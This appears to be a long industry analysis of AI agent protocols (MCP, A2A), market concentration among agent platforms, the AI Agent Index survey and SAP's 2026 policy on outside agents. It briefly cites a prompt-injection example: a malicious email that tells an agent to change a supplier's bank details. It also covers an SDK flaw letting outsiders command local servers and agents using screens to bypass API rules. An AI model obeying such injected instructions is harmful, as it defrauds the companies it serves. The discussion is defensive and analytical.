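On December 9, 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and soon gave it to the Linux Foundation, and IBM merged a competing protocol into it that August. A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). The foundation also hosts agentgateway, an open-source gateway for agent traffic. The foundation started with fewer than 40 members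 (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026) and had 305 by October 22, 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

MCP moved to a foundation about a year after its release, as Kubernetes had. Anthropic's main rivals were already using MCP by then, so neutral ownership cannot explain why they adopted it, though it may help explain why they still use it.

Developers usually build on MCP with a software development kit, a library that handles the protocol's messages. These kits had more than 97 million downloads a month when Anthropic donated the protocol, according to *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025), and more than 700 million in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, according to Soria Parra and Delimarsky. Downloads overstate the number of users, since automated systems often download the same library again each time they rebuild a program. But actual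 use also grew quickly. Tool calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), which does not give the January number.

A2A is less common than MCP. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents, found MCP in 20 of them and A2A in 6. Still, more than 150 organisations support A2A, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built it into their cloud platforms, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). SAP has chosen A2A over MCP as the route for outside agents.

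### What the protocols leave to whoever deploys them

The protocols give companies a common way to check who is calling and to limit what that caller can do. Both are optional in MCP, and the specification does not cover the design of the service that issues access tokens. The previous version, Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce" security principles such as user consent and data privacy "at the protocol level".

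MCP also leaves company policy to the deployer. If a company requires a manager to approve any correction above $1,000, the host, the gateway or the server has to apply that rule, because MCP has no standard way to express it. Limiting the purpose of an action is even harder, because a scope specifies a kind of action and not the reason for it. A token that lets an agent correct billing errors also lets it change invoices to hide a shortfall.

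Tasks that cross company boundaries are difficult to audit. In the delivery example, each company may keep good records of its own part, but neither protocol guarantees a joint record of the whole task that an investigator could follow. Xiong and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, conclude that real deployments of A2A will need more monitoring and better audit trails than the protocol guarantees. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) add in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the right to grant the authority. They propose a legal registry to fill this gap, so they have some reason to stress it, but the technical point seems correct. When A2A moved to the Linux Foundation, Google itself listed agent identity, delegated authority and governance policy as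 subjects for further standards.

The US National Security Agency similarly says in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that secure defaults for MCP have to come from careful implementation, clearer specifications and better testing tools. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that the weaknesses the agency lists include poor access controls and approval procedures, and limited audit logs.

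Much of what gateway and agent-management vendors sell fills these gaps. The policies, approvals and logs that customers build up in those products add to the switching costs that MCP does not remove.

### Whether an open standard prevents concentration

Supporters of the protocols expect them to keep the market open. The Linux Foundation expects A2A to reduce lock-in, and Axios reports that putting the two protocols under one organization could give companies more freedom to choose providers by cost or performance. The supporters are largely right about connectors. A company that builds an MCP server for its accounts can switch to another AI application and keep the server.

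The experience with Kubernetes suggests the benefit is limited. A company can move a container from Amazon's cloud to Google's fairly easily, but if the program inside relies on Amazon's database, sign-in service and network rules, much of the work of moving remains. Amazon, Microsoft and Google led the global cloud market in 2018 and still lead it today. Kubernetes may have helped Microsoft and Google compete with Amazon, and the market might have been more concentrated without it, but it clearly did not bring new companies to the top of the market.

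With agents, control could concentrate in the registries that list tools. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, analysed 177,436 agent tools that developers had published in public MCP repositories by February 2026. No company can review that many, so most companies will depend on someone else's list. The MCP project offers an open registry, and other organisations can use its design to run their own, but the most important lists will probably be the ones inside popular products such as ChatGPT. This kind of dependence can last for years. The Kubernetes project distributed its official software from an address that Google ran, and did not finish moving to a registry under its own control until 2023, eight years after the foundation took over.

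MCP may make the market for identity services more concentrated. An extension that MCP's maintainers released in June 2026 lets a company manage access to MCP servers through its identity provider, the service that signs employees in to all their applications. This improves control because an administrator can cut off an agent in one place. But it also gives the few large identity providers, such as Microsoft and Okta, another chokepoint, and a company can't easily replace the service that all its staff use to sign in.

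The evidence on hosting concentration is mixed. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare all support the July 2026 version of MCP in their services. Microsoft says its Foundry product has a single MCP endpoint that brings tools together and centralises governance, identity and monitoring. Smaller companies also host servers, including Manufact, which runs thousands. Because servers no longer have to store session data, almost any web host can run them, so hosting may stay more competitive than it did for Kubernetes. None of these announcements shows how traffic is divided among hosts.

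Influence over the standards has not spread as widely as ownership. The foundation now houses a gateway and the leading protocols for tools and for agents, and one of MCP's inventors is still a lead maintainer. Boysel's *Agentic AI Momentum Report* (2026), written for the foundation, examined 116 open-source agent projects and found that a small group of contributors does much of the work in some layers.

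### A flaw in the shared software kits

In December 2025 MCP's maintainers disclosed that the official Python and TypeScript development kits both left the same security protection off by default for servers running on a user's own computer (CVE-2025-66416 and CVE-2025-66414). Under certain conditions, an outsider could send commands to such a server and use its tools. Choosing a different vendor would not necessarily have helped, because competing vendors build on the same kits.

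The number of servers at risk was much smaller than the number of downloads, because the flaw affected only local servers that communicated over HTTP and did not require users to sign in. Most servers that companies host for many users would not fit that description. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 1.23.0 of the Python kit and 1.24.0 of the TypeScript kit, which turn the protection on for standard local set-ups. Developers with custom set-ups had to turn it on themselves.

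For the repair to reach users, every developer had to update the kit and release a new version of the server, and then users had to install it. This last step is often slow. Boysel found that the number of known but unpatched flaws across the agent projects grew about 2.6 times in six months. A hosting company can speed up the process by updating the software it runs for thousands of customers in a day, as cloud companies do with managed Kubernetes. Concentrated hosting can therefore reduce how long customers are exposed, though it can't stop a flaw in a shared kit from reaching everyone.

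## The market for agent platforms in 2025 and 2026

Vendors have continued to buy one another despite open standards. Among companies selling AI and data software to telecoms operators, there were as many acquisitions in the first half of 2025 as in all of 2024, and almost 70 per cent involved agents, according to Analysys Mason's *AI and data software providers are turning to acquisitions*. Acquisitions continued through 2026. The market share of each owner is much harder to determine than which companies it owns.

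### Who bought agent companies

The buyers fall roughly into business-software companies, security companies, AI developers and younger specialists. These are the main deals involving agents:

| Buyer | Company bought | What it makes | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | Moveworks | Agents and search for employees | Announced in early 2025 |
| Asana | StackAI | A tool for building agents without programming | May 2026 |
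| Salesforce | Fin | Customer-service agents | Closed by September 2026 |
| Palo Alto Networks | Portkey | A gateway for models and agents | May 2026 |
| SpaceX | Anysphere | Cursor, a coding tool | August 2026 |
| Meta | Conductor | An app that runs several coding agents at once | November 2026 |
| Bolt.new | Dokai | Agents for sales work, and software to orchestrate them | October 2026 |
| Automation Anywhere | Boost.ai | Text and voice agents for customer service | November 2026 |

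Salesforce bought the most companies. It launched its agent platform, Agentforce, in September 2024, and early customers struggled with poor data, inconsistent agents and confusing prices, according to *Salesforce Acquires Momentum, Completes Ten Deals in Six Months* (Fisher, 2026). Fisher sees the later acquisitions as fixes for those weaknesses. The largest was Informatica, at about $8 billion. The ten deals span eight months rather than the six in the title, since the first dates from June 2025. Salesforce's *Mergers and Acquisitions* page lists four more, for a total of at least 14 in about a year. *Salesforce Acquisitions in 2026* (Picu, 2026) also names Cresta and Braze, so the final count may be higher.

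Most of these companies are outside the integration layer. Cimulate helps shoppers find products, for example, and Qualified runs agents that talk to visitors on a company's website. Purchases like these let Agentforce do more kinds of work but give it no control over other vendors' agents. Informatica is the clearest exception, because its software connects data from many systems. Spindle AI may be another, since part of its product tracks how agents reason and perform.

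The Fin deal also combined two competitors. In June 2026, Salesforce agreed to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, formerly called Intercom, which has more than 30,000 customers (Salesforce, 2026). Salesforce already sold customer-service agents through Agentforce, so the deal must have raised concentration in that niche. Salesforce expected to complete the deal between November 2026 and January 2027, but *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that it had done so by September 10, 2026.

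Asana makes project management software. Nolan (2026) reports in *Asana was battered by the AI boom* that the company paid $75 million for StackAI, its first acquisition in 18 years, and had by then lost about half of its market value since the AI boom began. StackAI's customers use it to build agents that work across Salesforce, Oracle, SharePoint and other systems, so this small deal is more relevant to the integration layer than most of Salesforce's deals. Asana says StackAI will continue as a separate product and brand.

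Palo Alto Networks (2026), a security company, completed its purchase of Portkey on May 29. It describes Portkey's gateway as a "control plane" for monitoring, orchestrating and governing agents, and is adding it to Prisma AIRS, its AI security product. Of these deals, this one most directly transferred a chokepoint, because companies that send their agents' requests through Portkey now depend on Palo Alto Networks to keep the gateway running and secure.

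AI developers mostly bought tools for programmers. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, bought Anysphere for $60 billion in stock in a merger that took effect on August 14 (Nordqvist (2026), *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*; Moon (2026), *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*, also reported its completion). Meta bought Conductor for an undisclosed price, and on the day that news broke, OpenAI said it would buy Pierre, which makes tools for storing and managing code (Dina (2026), *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel*). Meta had already bought Stilla.ai, a Swedish start-up, as part of a push to bring AI to the commercial side of its messaging services (Fischer (2026), in *Scoop*, broke that story in September).

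Some smaller companies are also making acquisitions. Bolt.new, which offers a tool for building applications with AI, made its first acquisition when it bought Dokai (Lagonsin, 2026, *Bolt.new buys Dokai to bolster enterprise AI agents*). Automation Anywhere, which began in robotic process automation, bought Boost.ai so that its agents could talk to customers as well as complete tasks (Dina, 2026, *The AI agent wars are about to become the AI execution wars*).

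Apart from the Fin deal, most of these deals probably had little immediate effect on the concentration index, because the buyers had small shares of the markets they were entering. The same was true of Google's purchase of Apigee. But the new owners can bundle the products they bought with others they sell, and some now have a reason to favour their own agents.

### New entrants

New products are still appearing quickly. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that 24 had launched or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. They also mention an online directory of more than 600 agent products. These figures count products rather than vendors, though, and many of the new products come from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Salesforce.

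Some independent agent companies have not stayed independent for long. Conductor's founders started the company in 2024, launched its app in July 2025 and sold to Meta 16 months later. Moveworks, StackAI and Cursor were among the 95 products that Staufer and colleagues considered for their survey, and each already had a buyer or has attracted one since. Other independents, including n8n and Zapier, were still selling platforms for building agents at the end of 2025. New companies can clearly enter the market, but it is less certain that many can remain independent, and a count of launches will overstate the number of long-term competitors.

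### What the AI Agent Index found

Staufer and colleagues used language models to find 95 candidate agents, then kept the 30 that met their criteria on December 31, 2025. An agent had to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, make changes through tools that it selected, and adapt to new tasks. It also had to be prominent, based on search volume, popularity on the code-hosting site GitHub, or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to certain AI safety or transparency initiatives. It had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without programming skills. The final list contained 12 chat products, 5 agents that operate a web browser and 13 platforms for automating business work.

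Seven researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent from public sources. They did not test the agents, and only four companies sent substantive comments on the entries. The results therefore show what vendors disclose, and a product may well have a safety control that its vendor never documented.

Nearly all the agents relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Only the leading AI developers and Chinese companies ran their own models. Nine of the 30 agents, all business platforms, let users choose among model providers. HubSpot's Breeze, another business platform, selected a model automatically, but only from OpenAI's.

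Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four that could act autonomously had none: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only choice was to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. If an invoice agent on such a platform started making bad corrections, the company could stop it only by also stopping agents that were working properly, so an administrator might wait too long to act.

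Guardrails, meaning technical limits on harmful actions, were also uneven. Nine agents had no documented guardrails. Seven of the 13 business platforms had documented guardrails that customers could set up, but no documented sandbox (an isolated environment that limits the damage an agent can do). Salesforce, Zapier and OpenAI's AgentKit generally offered guardrails as optional modules. This weakens the safety case for concentration, because customers of the same platform may have different levels of protection even though an attack on the vendor could reach them all.

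Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of public safety information on each of 30 agents and found nothing for 135 of the 240 items. Business platforms were missing 66 per cent of the items, browser agents 60 per cent and chat products 44 per cent. Twenty-five agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about testing by outsiders. Claude Code was the only product with information on all eight items.

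Vendors of business platforms tended to treat safety as a matter of data security and compliance certificates. Those certificates are useful, but they don't show what an agent will do if it reads a malicious email with instructions to change a supplier's bank details. Only four products had safety reports on the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A report on the underlying model can't replace these, because the danger also depends on the agent's tools and permissions.

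The survey is almost a year old, and it left out specialised products and gateways. Microsoft's Agent 365 went on general sale after the survey ended. The counts have probably changed, but the gaps at business platforms still matter because those products connect most closely to company records.

### Shared models and shared platforms

Many companies can share the integration layer even if their platforms all depend on three model families. Suppose ten agent platforms have equal numbers of customers, and the customers on each platform are split equally among three models. The concentration index is 1,000 for platforms and about 3,300 for models. Two customers picked at random have a 10 per cent chance of sharing a platform and a 33 per cent chance of sharing a model.

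Staufer and colleagues point out that customers who share a model are exposed to the same outages, price increases and declines in safety. But a gateway or agent platform often holds the access tokens for a customer's accounts, which the model's developer usually does not. An intruder at the gateway or platform could use those tokens directly, whereas an intruder at the model's developer would have to manipulate the model's replies and get the resulting actions past the customer's controls.

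Model developers and gateways can also apply different safety controls. A developer can train a model to refuse requests that are harmful in almost any setting, but it can't easily know whether a particular employee is authorized to correct a particular invoice. A gateway can check this against the company's rules.

Models are also easier to replace than platforms, at least on the nine platforms that offer a choice of model. A customer that switches models may have to adjust its prompts and repeat its tests, but it does not have to move its workflows, permissions or logs, as it would if it switched platforms.

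Staufer and colleagues note that having few models helps evaluators by letting them concentrate on studying those few. This helps less with agents, since the same model may be harmless when it can only read invoices but dangerous when it can pay them.

OpenAI and Google sell both models and agent platforms. If a customer buys both from the same company, that company could interrupt the agents' reasoning and their access to the customer's systems at the same time.

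### Why there is no sound concentration index

Futurum's survey from the first half of 2026 covers how companies obtain AI and gives no vendor shares. It found that 51.0 per cent of organisations combined purchased AI with their own, 24.9 per cent relied mainly on vendors' products and 20.1 per cent mainly built in-house. Kirkpatrick interprets this as a preference for neutral orchestration, but that does not follow, because a company that runs everything through Microsoft's platform and builds a few of its own agents there could also be in the first group. The survey does show that about three-quarters of organisations buy a substantial part of their AI.

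Salesforce reported that its agent platform, Agentforce, had $1.2 billion in annual recurring revenue, roughly the yearly value of current subscriptions, in the quarter that ended in April 2026. Its market share depends on how the market is defined. If the market were worth $5 billion a year, Agentforce would have a 24 per cent share and add 576 points to the concentration index. If it were worth $20 billion, Agentforce would have 6 per cent and add 36 points.

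Other vendors' revenue is hard to compare with this figure. Microsoft sells Agent 365 both separately and in a package, and any split of the package's price among its parts is partly arbitrary. A company that builds its own platform generates no platform revenue. Counting customers instead would count a company that uses three vendors three times, so the index would no longer give the probability that two companies share a vendor.

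The AI Agent Index does not show how concentrated the market is either. Giving its 13 business platforms equal shares would produce a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 770, but it would treat n8n as if it were as large as Microsoft. For safety, the most useful measure would be the share of agents' tool calls that each vendor could block. Vendors have most of the data needed to calculate this share but little reason to publish it.

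Larger companies are gaining control of some gateways and orchestration products through acquisitions, but these deals don't yet establish whether the market has passed the 1,800-point threshold that American authorities use.

### Whether coding agents make switching cheap

High switching costs kept customers with the old business suites. Those costs might matter less if coding agents can do most of the programming in a migration. A company could use the agents to rebuild its connectors, translate its workflows into another platform's format and write tests that compare the old results with the new ones.

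A company leaving an agent platform may not be able to see the platform's code or export its full history. It also has to recreate permissions correctly, since a mistake could let an agent pay invoices it should only read. Managers and auditors then have to approve the new system, and employees have to learn it.

Suppose a migration costs $1 million, of which $500,000 is programming, $200,000 is moving records and permissions, and $300,000 is testing, approval and training. If coding agents cut the programming cost by 80 per cent, the total falls to $600,000. Even free programming would leave half of the original cost. The proportional saving would be smaller for a business suite, where training and changes to working practices make up more of the cost, and larger for a simple gateway.

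Conductor stopped accepting new users on November 4 and planned to close its cloud service on November 20, which left customers about two weeks to export their work. The notice was short, but switching was relatively easy because most of what users produced was code, which they could take to another tool. Switching from an agent platform for accounting could be harder, because its approvals and records may have little meaning outside it.

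Coding agents may also make it cheaper to start a rival platform or build one in-house, which would reduce concentration somewhat. Established vendors can respond by limiting exports or charging for access to data, and better programming tools cannot overcome these restrictions. Lock-in will therefore probably depend less on how much work it takes to switch and more on what the vendor permits.

### Three forecasts

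Kirkpatrick expects neutral orchestration to do well. He distinguishes the "inner" orchestration of one agent's tools and reasoning from the "outer" orchestration of many agents across vendors and departments. Companies with agents from several sources need the outer kind and may distrust a coordinator that sells competing agents. Kirkpatrick notes that vendors publicly support open standards while privately tuning their products to favour their own agents.

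His examples of neutral products include Bedrock, which belongs to Amazon, and AutoGen, which came from Microsoft, so they are less independent than they sound. Conductor was neutral in a more practical sense, because it ran agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI. But now that Meta has bought the company, existing users can count on updates to the desktop app only until early 2027. AI Tech Connect is more optimistic about the recent deals, arguing that customers can replace gateways and orchestration separately because buyers treat them as separate products. That will hold only as long as the new owners keep selling them separately and supporting competitors' products.

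Security companies may be the most likely to stay neutral. Palo Alto Networks does not sell accounting software or a leading AI model, so it has less reason than Salesforce or OpenAI to favour particular agents. A large vendor like this could treat all of its customers' agents fairly. But the gateway market could still become concentrated under this version of the forecast.

Model developers may have an advantage in this market because nearly every agent depends on their models. They also have popular chat products that employees can use to give agents instructions and that can connect to business systems over MCP. OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding software in ChatGPT Agent, so it can coordinate safety measures across both. Staufer and colleagues found that large AI companies published the most thorough safety information, which may help them win cautious customers.

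These advantages are strongest in software development. The acquisitions of Cursor, Conductor and Pierre all involved tools for programmers, and success there does not show that the same companies can manage payroll or accounting. Model developers also compete with each other, which limits their power over customers who can choose between models. The developers could still win more of the market by improving their agents so much that employees prefer to do all their work through them.

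Business suites have the records that agents need, along with existing contracts and permissions. Agentforce's recurring revenue grew 205 per cent in a year, roughly tripling from about $390 million. This is the best evidence that customers will buy agents from a suite vendor, even after a poor start. Many may have added Agentforce to an existing Salesforce contract, though, so the growth does not show that they rejected a neutral product.

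If the suites win, one company might not dominate the market. ERP Today's *Recent Acquisitions Announcements Show Enterprise Software Vendors Are Buying the AI Execution Layer* warns that each vendor is building agent controls around its own products. A customer could end up with Salesforce managing its customer-facing agents, Coupa its purchasing agents, and Asana its project coordination agents. The market-wide concentration index might then be moderate even though each vendor was the only practical choice for its part of the business. No single administrator would have a complete view of the agents, and a fault at any of the three vendors could still affect many companies.

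Suites will probably control most agents that change the records they hold, while model developers do best in programming and general office work and a few large vendors sell software for overseeing everyone's agents, as Microsoft is already trying to do with Agent 365. This forecast is uncertain, mainly because the market is young and the products are changing quickly. Even if other companies build better agents, the suites keep the advantage of deciding which outside agents may access their records and on what terms.

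## SAP's 2026 rule on outside AI agents

On April 27, 2026, SAP published a short policy on its application programming interfaces (APIs), which other programs use to read and change records in SAP's software. SAP (2026) prohibits connecting these APIs to AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls", except through routes it has endorsed. That description fits almost any agent. The same clause bans large-scale data extraction outside endorsed routes. Customers may not use proxies, gateways or custom code to get around either ban, and SAP may slow, suspend or end the access of anyone who breaks the rules.

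The rule mostly does not affect ordinary integrations. For example, a program that copies each new order from a web shop into SAP through a published API can keep running, because a programmer set its steps in advance.

### The contractual rule and the technical block

Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) warned customers that enforcement would begin on June 9. That day, SAP released a security patch that blocks outside use of an interface called ODP-RFC. SAP built the interface for internal use, but data tools had come to rely on it to copy SAP records in bulk. In Forrester's example, a manufacturer that fed its finance data into Microsoft's analytics software this way would lose the feed.

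The patch has little to do with agents. According to ASUG's *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026), a user group's account of a June 30 SAP webinar, affected customers can suspend the patch until December 31, 2026, and can still get the same data through a different interface. At the time of the webinar, ODP-RFC was the only interface SAP had expressly prohibited, though SAP expected to add others.

SAP has announced no comparable block for agents. In its webinar slides, SAP promises "no automatic blocks" and says it will talk to the customer before restricting anything. An agent that breaches the policy may therefore keep working if it calls a published API with valid credentials. For now, SAP's control over agents depends largely on whether customers are willing to comply and whether SAP can spot those who don't.

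### What an outside agent has to do

Suppose the company in the invoice example kept its accounts in SAP and used another vendor's agent to change twelve chairs to ten. SAP would prefer the agent to hand the job to Joule, SAP's own assistant, over A2A. Joule would then work out the steps, using SAP's map of how business records relate, and make the calls itself.

Two models now interpret one request, which adds cost and delay. Techzine (2026) also objects that the result becomes less predictable. Joule can start a fixed workflow, but it first has to interpret the other agent's request. SAP's chief customer officer, Thomas Saueressig, told Techzine that companies should use ordinary automation for rule-based work. That doesn't help if an outside agent starts the work, because the policy restricts the agent's API calls.

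The company could instead use SAP's MCP Gateway, which SAP began rolling out on June 30. An administrator turns the invoice API into a tool, and the outside agent registers and receives its own credentials for that tool. The gateway limits the agent's traffic and records its calls. The agent's own model chooses the steps, but it lacks Joule's business context. The gateway comes with the two higher editions of SAP's integration product, and Techzine reports an extra charge per call.

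The company can also run its own MCP server if it accepts the security risk. Under SAP's guide to third-party MCP access, the server must exchange the employee's access token for a new one instead of passing it on. The new token must identify both the agent and the employee and permit only what the tool needs. This is stricter than running every operation under the employee's identity, as Microsoft's Business Central connector does. If the agent changed the wrong invoice, an investigator could see from SAP's records that the agent had made the change and for whom.

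### How far SAP has softened the rule

In May, Saueressig told Techzine that A2A through Joule was the only way for agents to access SAP's systems. By the end of June, SAP was allowing customers to run other MCP servers and said its own gateway was optional. *SAP's Updated API Policy* (Koster, 2026) explains that a later version of SAP's FAQ also made clear that customers could keep using outside AI platforms. SAP seems to have made these concessions in guidance without changing the April text.

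SAP's position on customers' own MCP servers is somewhat unclear. It allows them only if the customer follows the entire API policy, including the section that bans agents outside endorsed routes. This permission makes sense only if such a server counts as an endorsed route, and SAP does list it among its reference architectures. But SAP's *Model Context Protocol Adapter*, a tool that turns custom applications into MCP servers, carries a warning that it is not an endorsed route, so a cautious company lawyer might well advise waiting.

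Outside agents can connect to SAP, and its chief technology officer, Philipp Herzig, said in October that its agent gateway provided "full interoperability" (Tredger, 2026, *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule*). But connecting does not put a competitor's agent on equal terms. According to its guide, SAP gives agents built in its own development tool, Joule Studio, access to MCP servers that it has enriched with business context.

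### SAP's reasons

SAP's best argument is that outside agents can slow down a shared system for other customers. An agent that can't interpret SAP's records often works by trial and error, so it makes many more calls. Christof Momm, a software architect at SAP, said in the June webinar that SAP had already throttled some customers to keep them from slowing down others on the same system. Those other customers didn't choose to use the agent and can't protect themselves from it, so the operator of a shared platform has good reason to intervene.

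The security argument is also reasonable. SAP worries about "shadow agents" that get past a company's usual defences, and about MCP servers that store long-lived passwords or contain malicious code. In a sponsored article for SAP, Anirban Majumdar, who heads the office of its chief technology officer, notes that in the week the policy appeared, attackers compromised software packages used by SAP developers. This is a reason to check connectors carefully, but a weaker reason to send requests through Joule, since a compromised agent could send Joule a harmful task too.

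Majumdar also describes a query about an employee's manager and colleagues that used 565,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) with a standard MCP server and 80,000 with a better-designed one. The cost fell from $1.70 to $0.24. The example shows that good tools reduce waste, but other companies could build them too.

SAP also has a commercial reason, which it acknowledges fairly openly. Its chief executive, Christian Klein, said that SAP would not charge customers for access to their own data but would protect the knowledge built into its software, according to ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access*. Majumdar argues that an agent reading sales orders also learns how SAP represents a business. If so, SAP would have a commercial reason to object to even a perfectly secure agent.

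### The case against the rule

DSAG, the German-speaking SAP user group, accepts that SAP has legitimate concerns about security and stability, but argues in *New SAP API Policy* (2026) that the restrictions seem to go beyond what is technically necessary. It was unclear whether the documents that define a permitted API were part of customers' contracts, or what would happen when those contracts came up for renewal. DSAG wants written protection for existing integrations and no retroactive changes. SAP's later guidance addresses some of these points, but SAP can change guidance more easily than a contract.

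Forrester objects mainly to SAP's pricing. SAP made it free to use Joule Studio and run its agents until the end of 2026, but as of May it had not published its 2027 prices. Customers could therefore spend months building on SAP's routes before learning what they cost. Forrester also claimed that outside agents could reach SAP data only through Joule, but SAP's concessions in June made that claim out of date.

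Techzine contrasts SAP with two competitors. In April, Salesforce announced Headless 360, which makes its data, workflows and actions available to outside agents, partly through more than 60 new MCP tools. ServiceNow followed in May with Action Fabric, which opens its workflows and approval chains to any agent. In both cases, an outside agent can start a fixed procedure without a second model interpreting the request. This is evidence that Joule isn't needed as an intermediary, because the approval steps apply whichever agent makes the call. However, the evidence comes from product launches, which don't show how well the controls work under attack.

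Salesforce is also less open than this comparison suggests. In 2025 it changed the terms for Slack, its messaging product, to stop other companies from copying messages in bulk through the API, which hurt rival AI search tools. A vendor's openness can vary by product, depending on where it faces competition.

Critics also suspect that SAP is protecting a product that few customers have chosen. Techzine cites a 2026 DSAG survey in which 3 per cent of SAP customers used Joule in production, while 77 per cent of those active in AI used Microsoft's Copilot. Saueressig replied that fewer than 100 organisations had taken part and that the sample was not representative. He also said 68 per cent of SAP's Fortune 500 customers used its AI, but that figure includes AI features other than Joule.

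The sample size is the weaker part of his objection. If the respondents were a random sample of nearly 100 customers, a true share much above 10 per cent would be unlikely. But DSAG's respondents may differ from SAP's customers elsewhere, and Joule's use may have grown since the survey. The survey's two percentages also have different denominators, so Copilot isn't necessarily 25 times as popular as Joule. Low use of Joule would give SAP a motive to favour it, but wouldn't prove that SAP acted on that motive.

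### The Diageo ruling

SAP has charged for access by outside software before. Diageo, a drinks company, connected its SAP system to two applications built on Salesforce, one for its sales staff and one for customers placing orders. SAP argued that these people were using its software indirectly and that Diageo had to pay for them. In February 2017, the High Court in London agreed that Diageo owed additional fees but left the amount to be decided later. SAP had claimed more than £54 million, a figure Techzine wrongly reports as the judge's.

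SAP also sought a reported $600 million from the brewer AB InBev before they settled. In 2018 SAP introduced a pricing model called Digital Access, which charges for certain types of document that outside software creates in SAP.

The Diageo case depended on what the contract counted as use, so it didn't matter that the salespeople and customers never opened an SAP screen. This explains why DSAG is concerned about the legal status of the new policy. A company that connects an agent today could find at its next renewal that SAP considers the agent's work billable. The ruling does not settle how SAP may charge for agents, but it gives customers good reason to get the terms in writing.

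### Why platforms resist agents

*Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that large consumer platforms have two reasons to resist outside agents. Agents skip the advertisements that pay for the platform, and they may become the place where users start every task. The first reason hardly applies to SAP, which sells software, but the second does apply. If employees give all their instructions to Copilot, SAP becomes a store of records that they reach through Microsoft's product, and Microsoft gains more influence over what those employees buy next.

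Lin and colleagues also point out that restricting APIs does not stop agents that click through screens as a person would. A strict API rule could therefore reduce safety. If the approved routes are too expensive or too limited, some companies will probably use these agents instead. An agent that signs in as an employee and operates SAP's screens has no separate identity in the records, and SAP may have trouble distinguishing it from the employee.

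*Delegation Rights* formally models the conflict. A user, an agent's developer and a platform each invest in making the agent work, then bargain over the value it creates. Each party receives its Shapley value, which is its average contribution across all the orders in which the three could join the deal. If the platform can veto the agent, the user and developer can create no value without its consent. If the user has a protected right to use an agent, the two can create some value *v* without the platform. With investments held fixed, this right raises the user's and the developer's payoffs by *v*/6 each and lowers the platform's by *v*/3.

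Suppose an invoice agent could save a company $600,000 a year without SAP's cooperation. A protected right would move $200,000 of the bargaining payoff from SAP to the company and the agent's developer, $100,000 each. SAP would therefore have a reason to keep its veto even if the agent were completely safe. The veto also discourages the company and the developer from investing, since they expect SAP to take more of the gains. But an unrestricted right is also a problem, because the developer doesn't bear the full cost of outages or leaks that its agent causes.

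The paper proposes a compromise called certified delegation. The platform can't refuse access to an agent that meets a published safety standard merely because a machine is making the calls, but it may still refuse other agents. In an illustrative simulation, society loses 19.5 per cent of the best achievable value when the platform has a veto, 17.5 per cent when users have an unrestricted right, and 9.5 per cent under certification.

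The parameters are invented, so the percentages don't measure anything about SAP's actual market. In the model, removing the veto recovers only two percentage points, and most of the improvement comes from making the developer invest enough to meet the standard. That investment is more than the developer would choose to make in its own interest, so the scheme might need subsidies or other incentives. The model is therefore better support for a demanding common standard than for just forcing platforms to open up.

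### Telling safety from self-interest

SAP has shown that the owner of a system of record can, without waiting for a law, require every agent with approved access to have a separate identity, limited permissions and traffic limits. Few other companies could do this for so many organisations at once. But these controls cover only what agents do in SAP's systems, and SAP sells a competing agent. All for One (2026), a consultancy that works with SAP's products, concludes that SAP's interest in governance can't be entirely separated from the advantage to its own platforms.

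Outsiders can't observe SAP's motives, but they could check how it applies the rule. The most informative test is whether a competitor's agent that meets the same security standard as Joule gets the same tools, traffic limits and prices. Some differences might be justified, since SAP can test and update Joule itself, but SAP should be able to name the specific risk behind each difference and say what a competitor would have to do to remove it. On the evidence so far, SAP passes this test only in part, because it now admits outside agents by several routes but keeps some of the most useful tools for agents built with its own software.

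Fees are another clue to whether the rule is meant to protect a shared system. If SAP charges for agent traffic because of the load, correcting an invoice in three calls should cost much less than correcting it in 300, and Joule's calls should count at the same rate. A high charge per call on outside agents alone would be hard to explain as protection.

*Delegation Rights* recommends that refusals of access follow published standards, have their technical reasons logged, and be open to appeal, with temporary suspensions allowed in emergencies. SAP's policy has no appeal procedure, and Forrester found no numerical threshold for large-scale extraction. Vague limits let SAP respond to new threats, but they also make it easy to treat a competitor more harshly than a partner.

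Existing rules offer limited help. The policy does not affect any legal duty to let customers export their data, but exporting invoices is different from letting an agent correct them in place. SAP's commitments to the European Commission concern support contracts. *Delegation Rights* suggests independent auditors under public oversight where a platform competes with the agents it judges, as SAP does. To run the tests above, an auditor would need SAP's records of refused agents and of Joule's traffic, and the prices each customer pays.

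## Microsoft Agent 365: one registry for many vendors' agents

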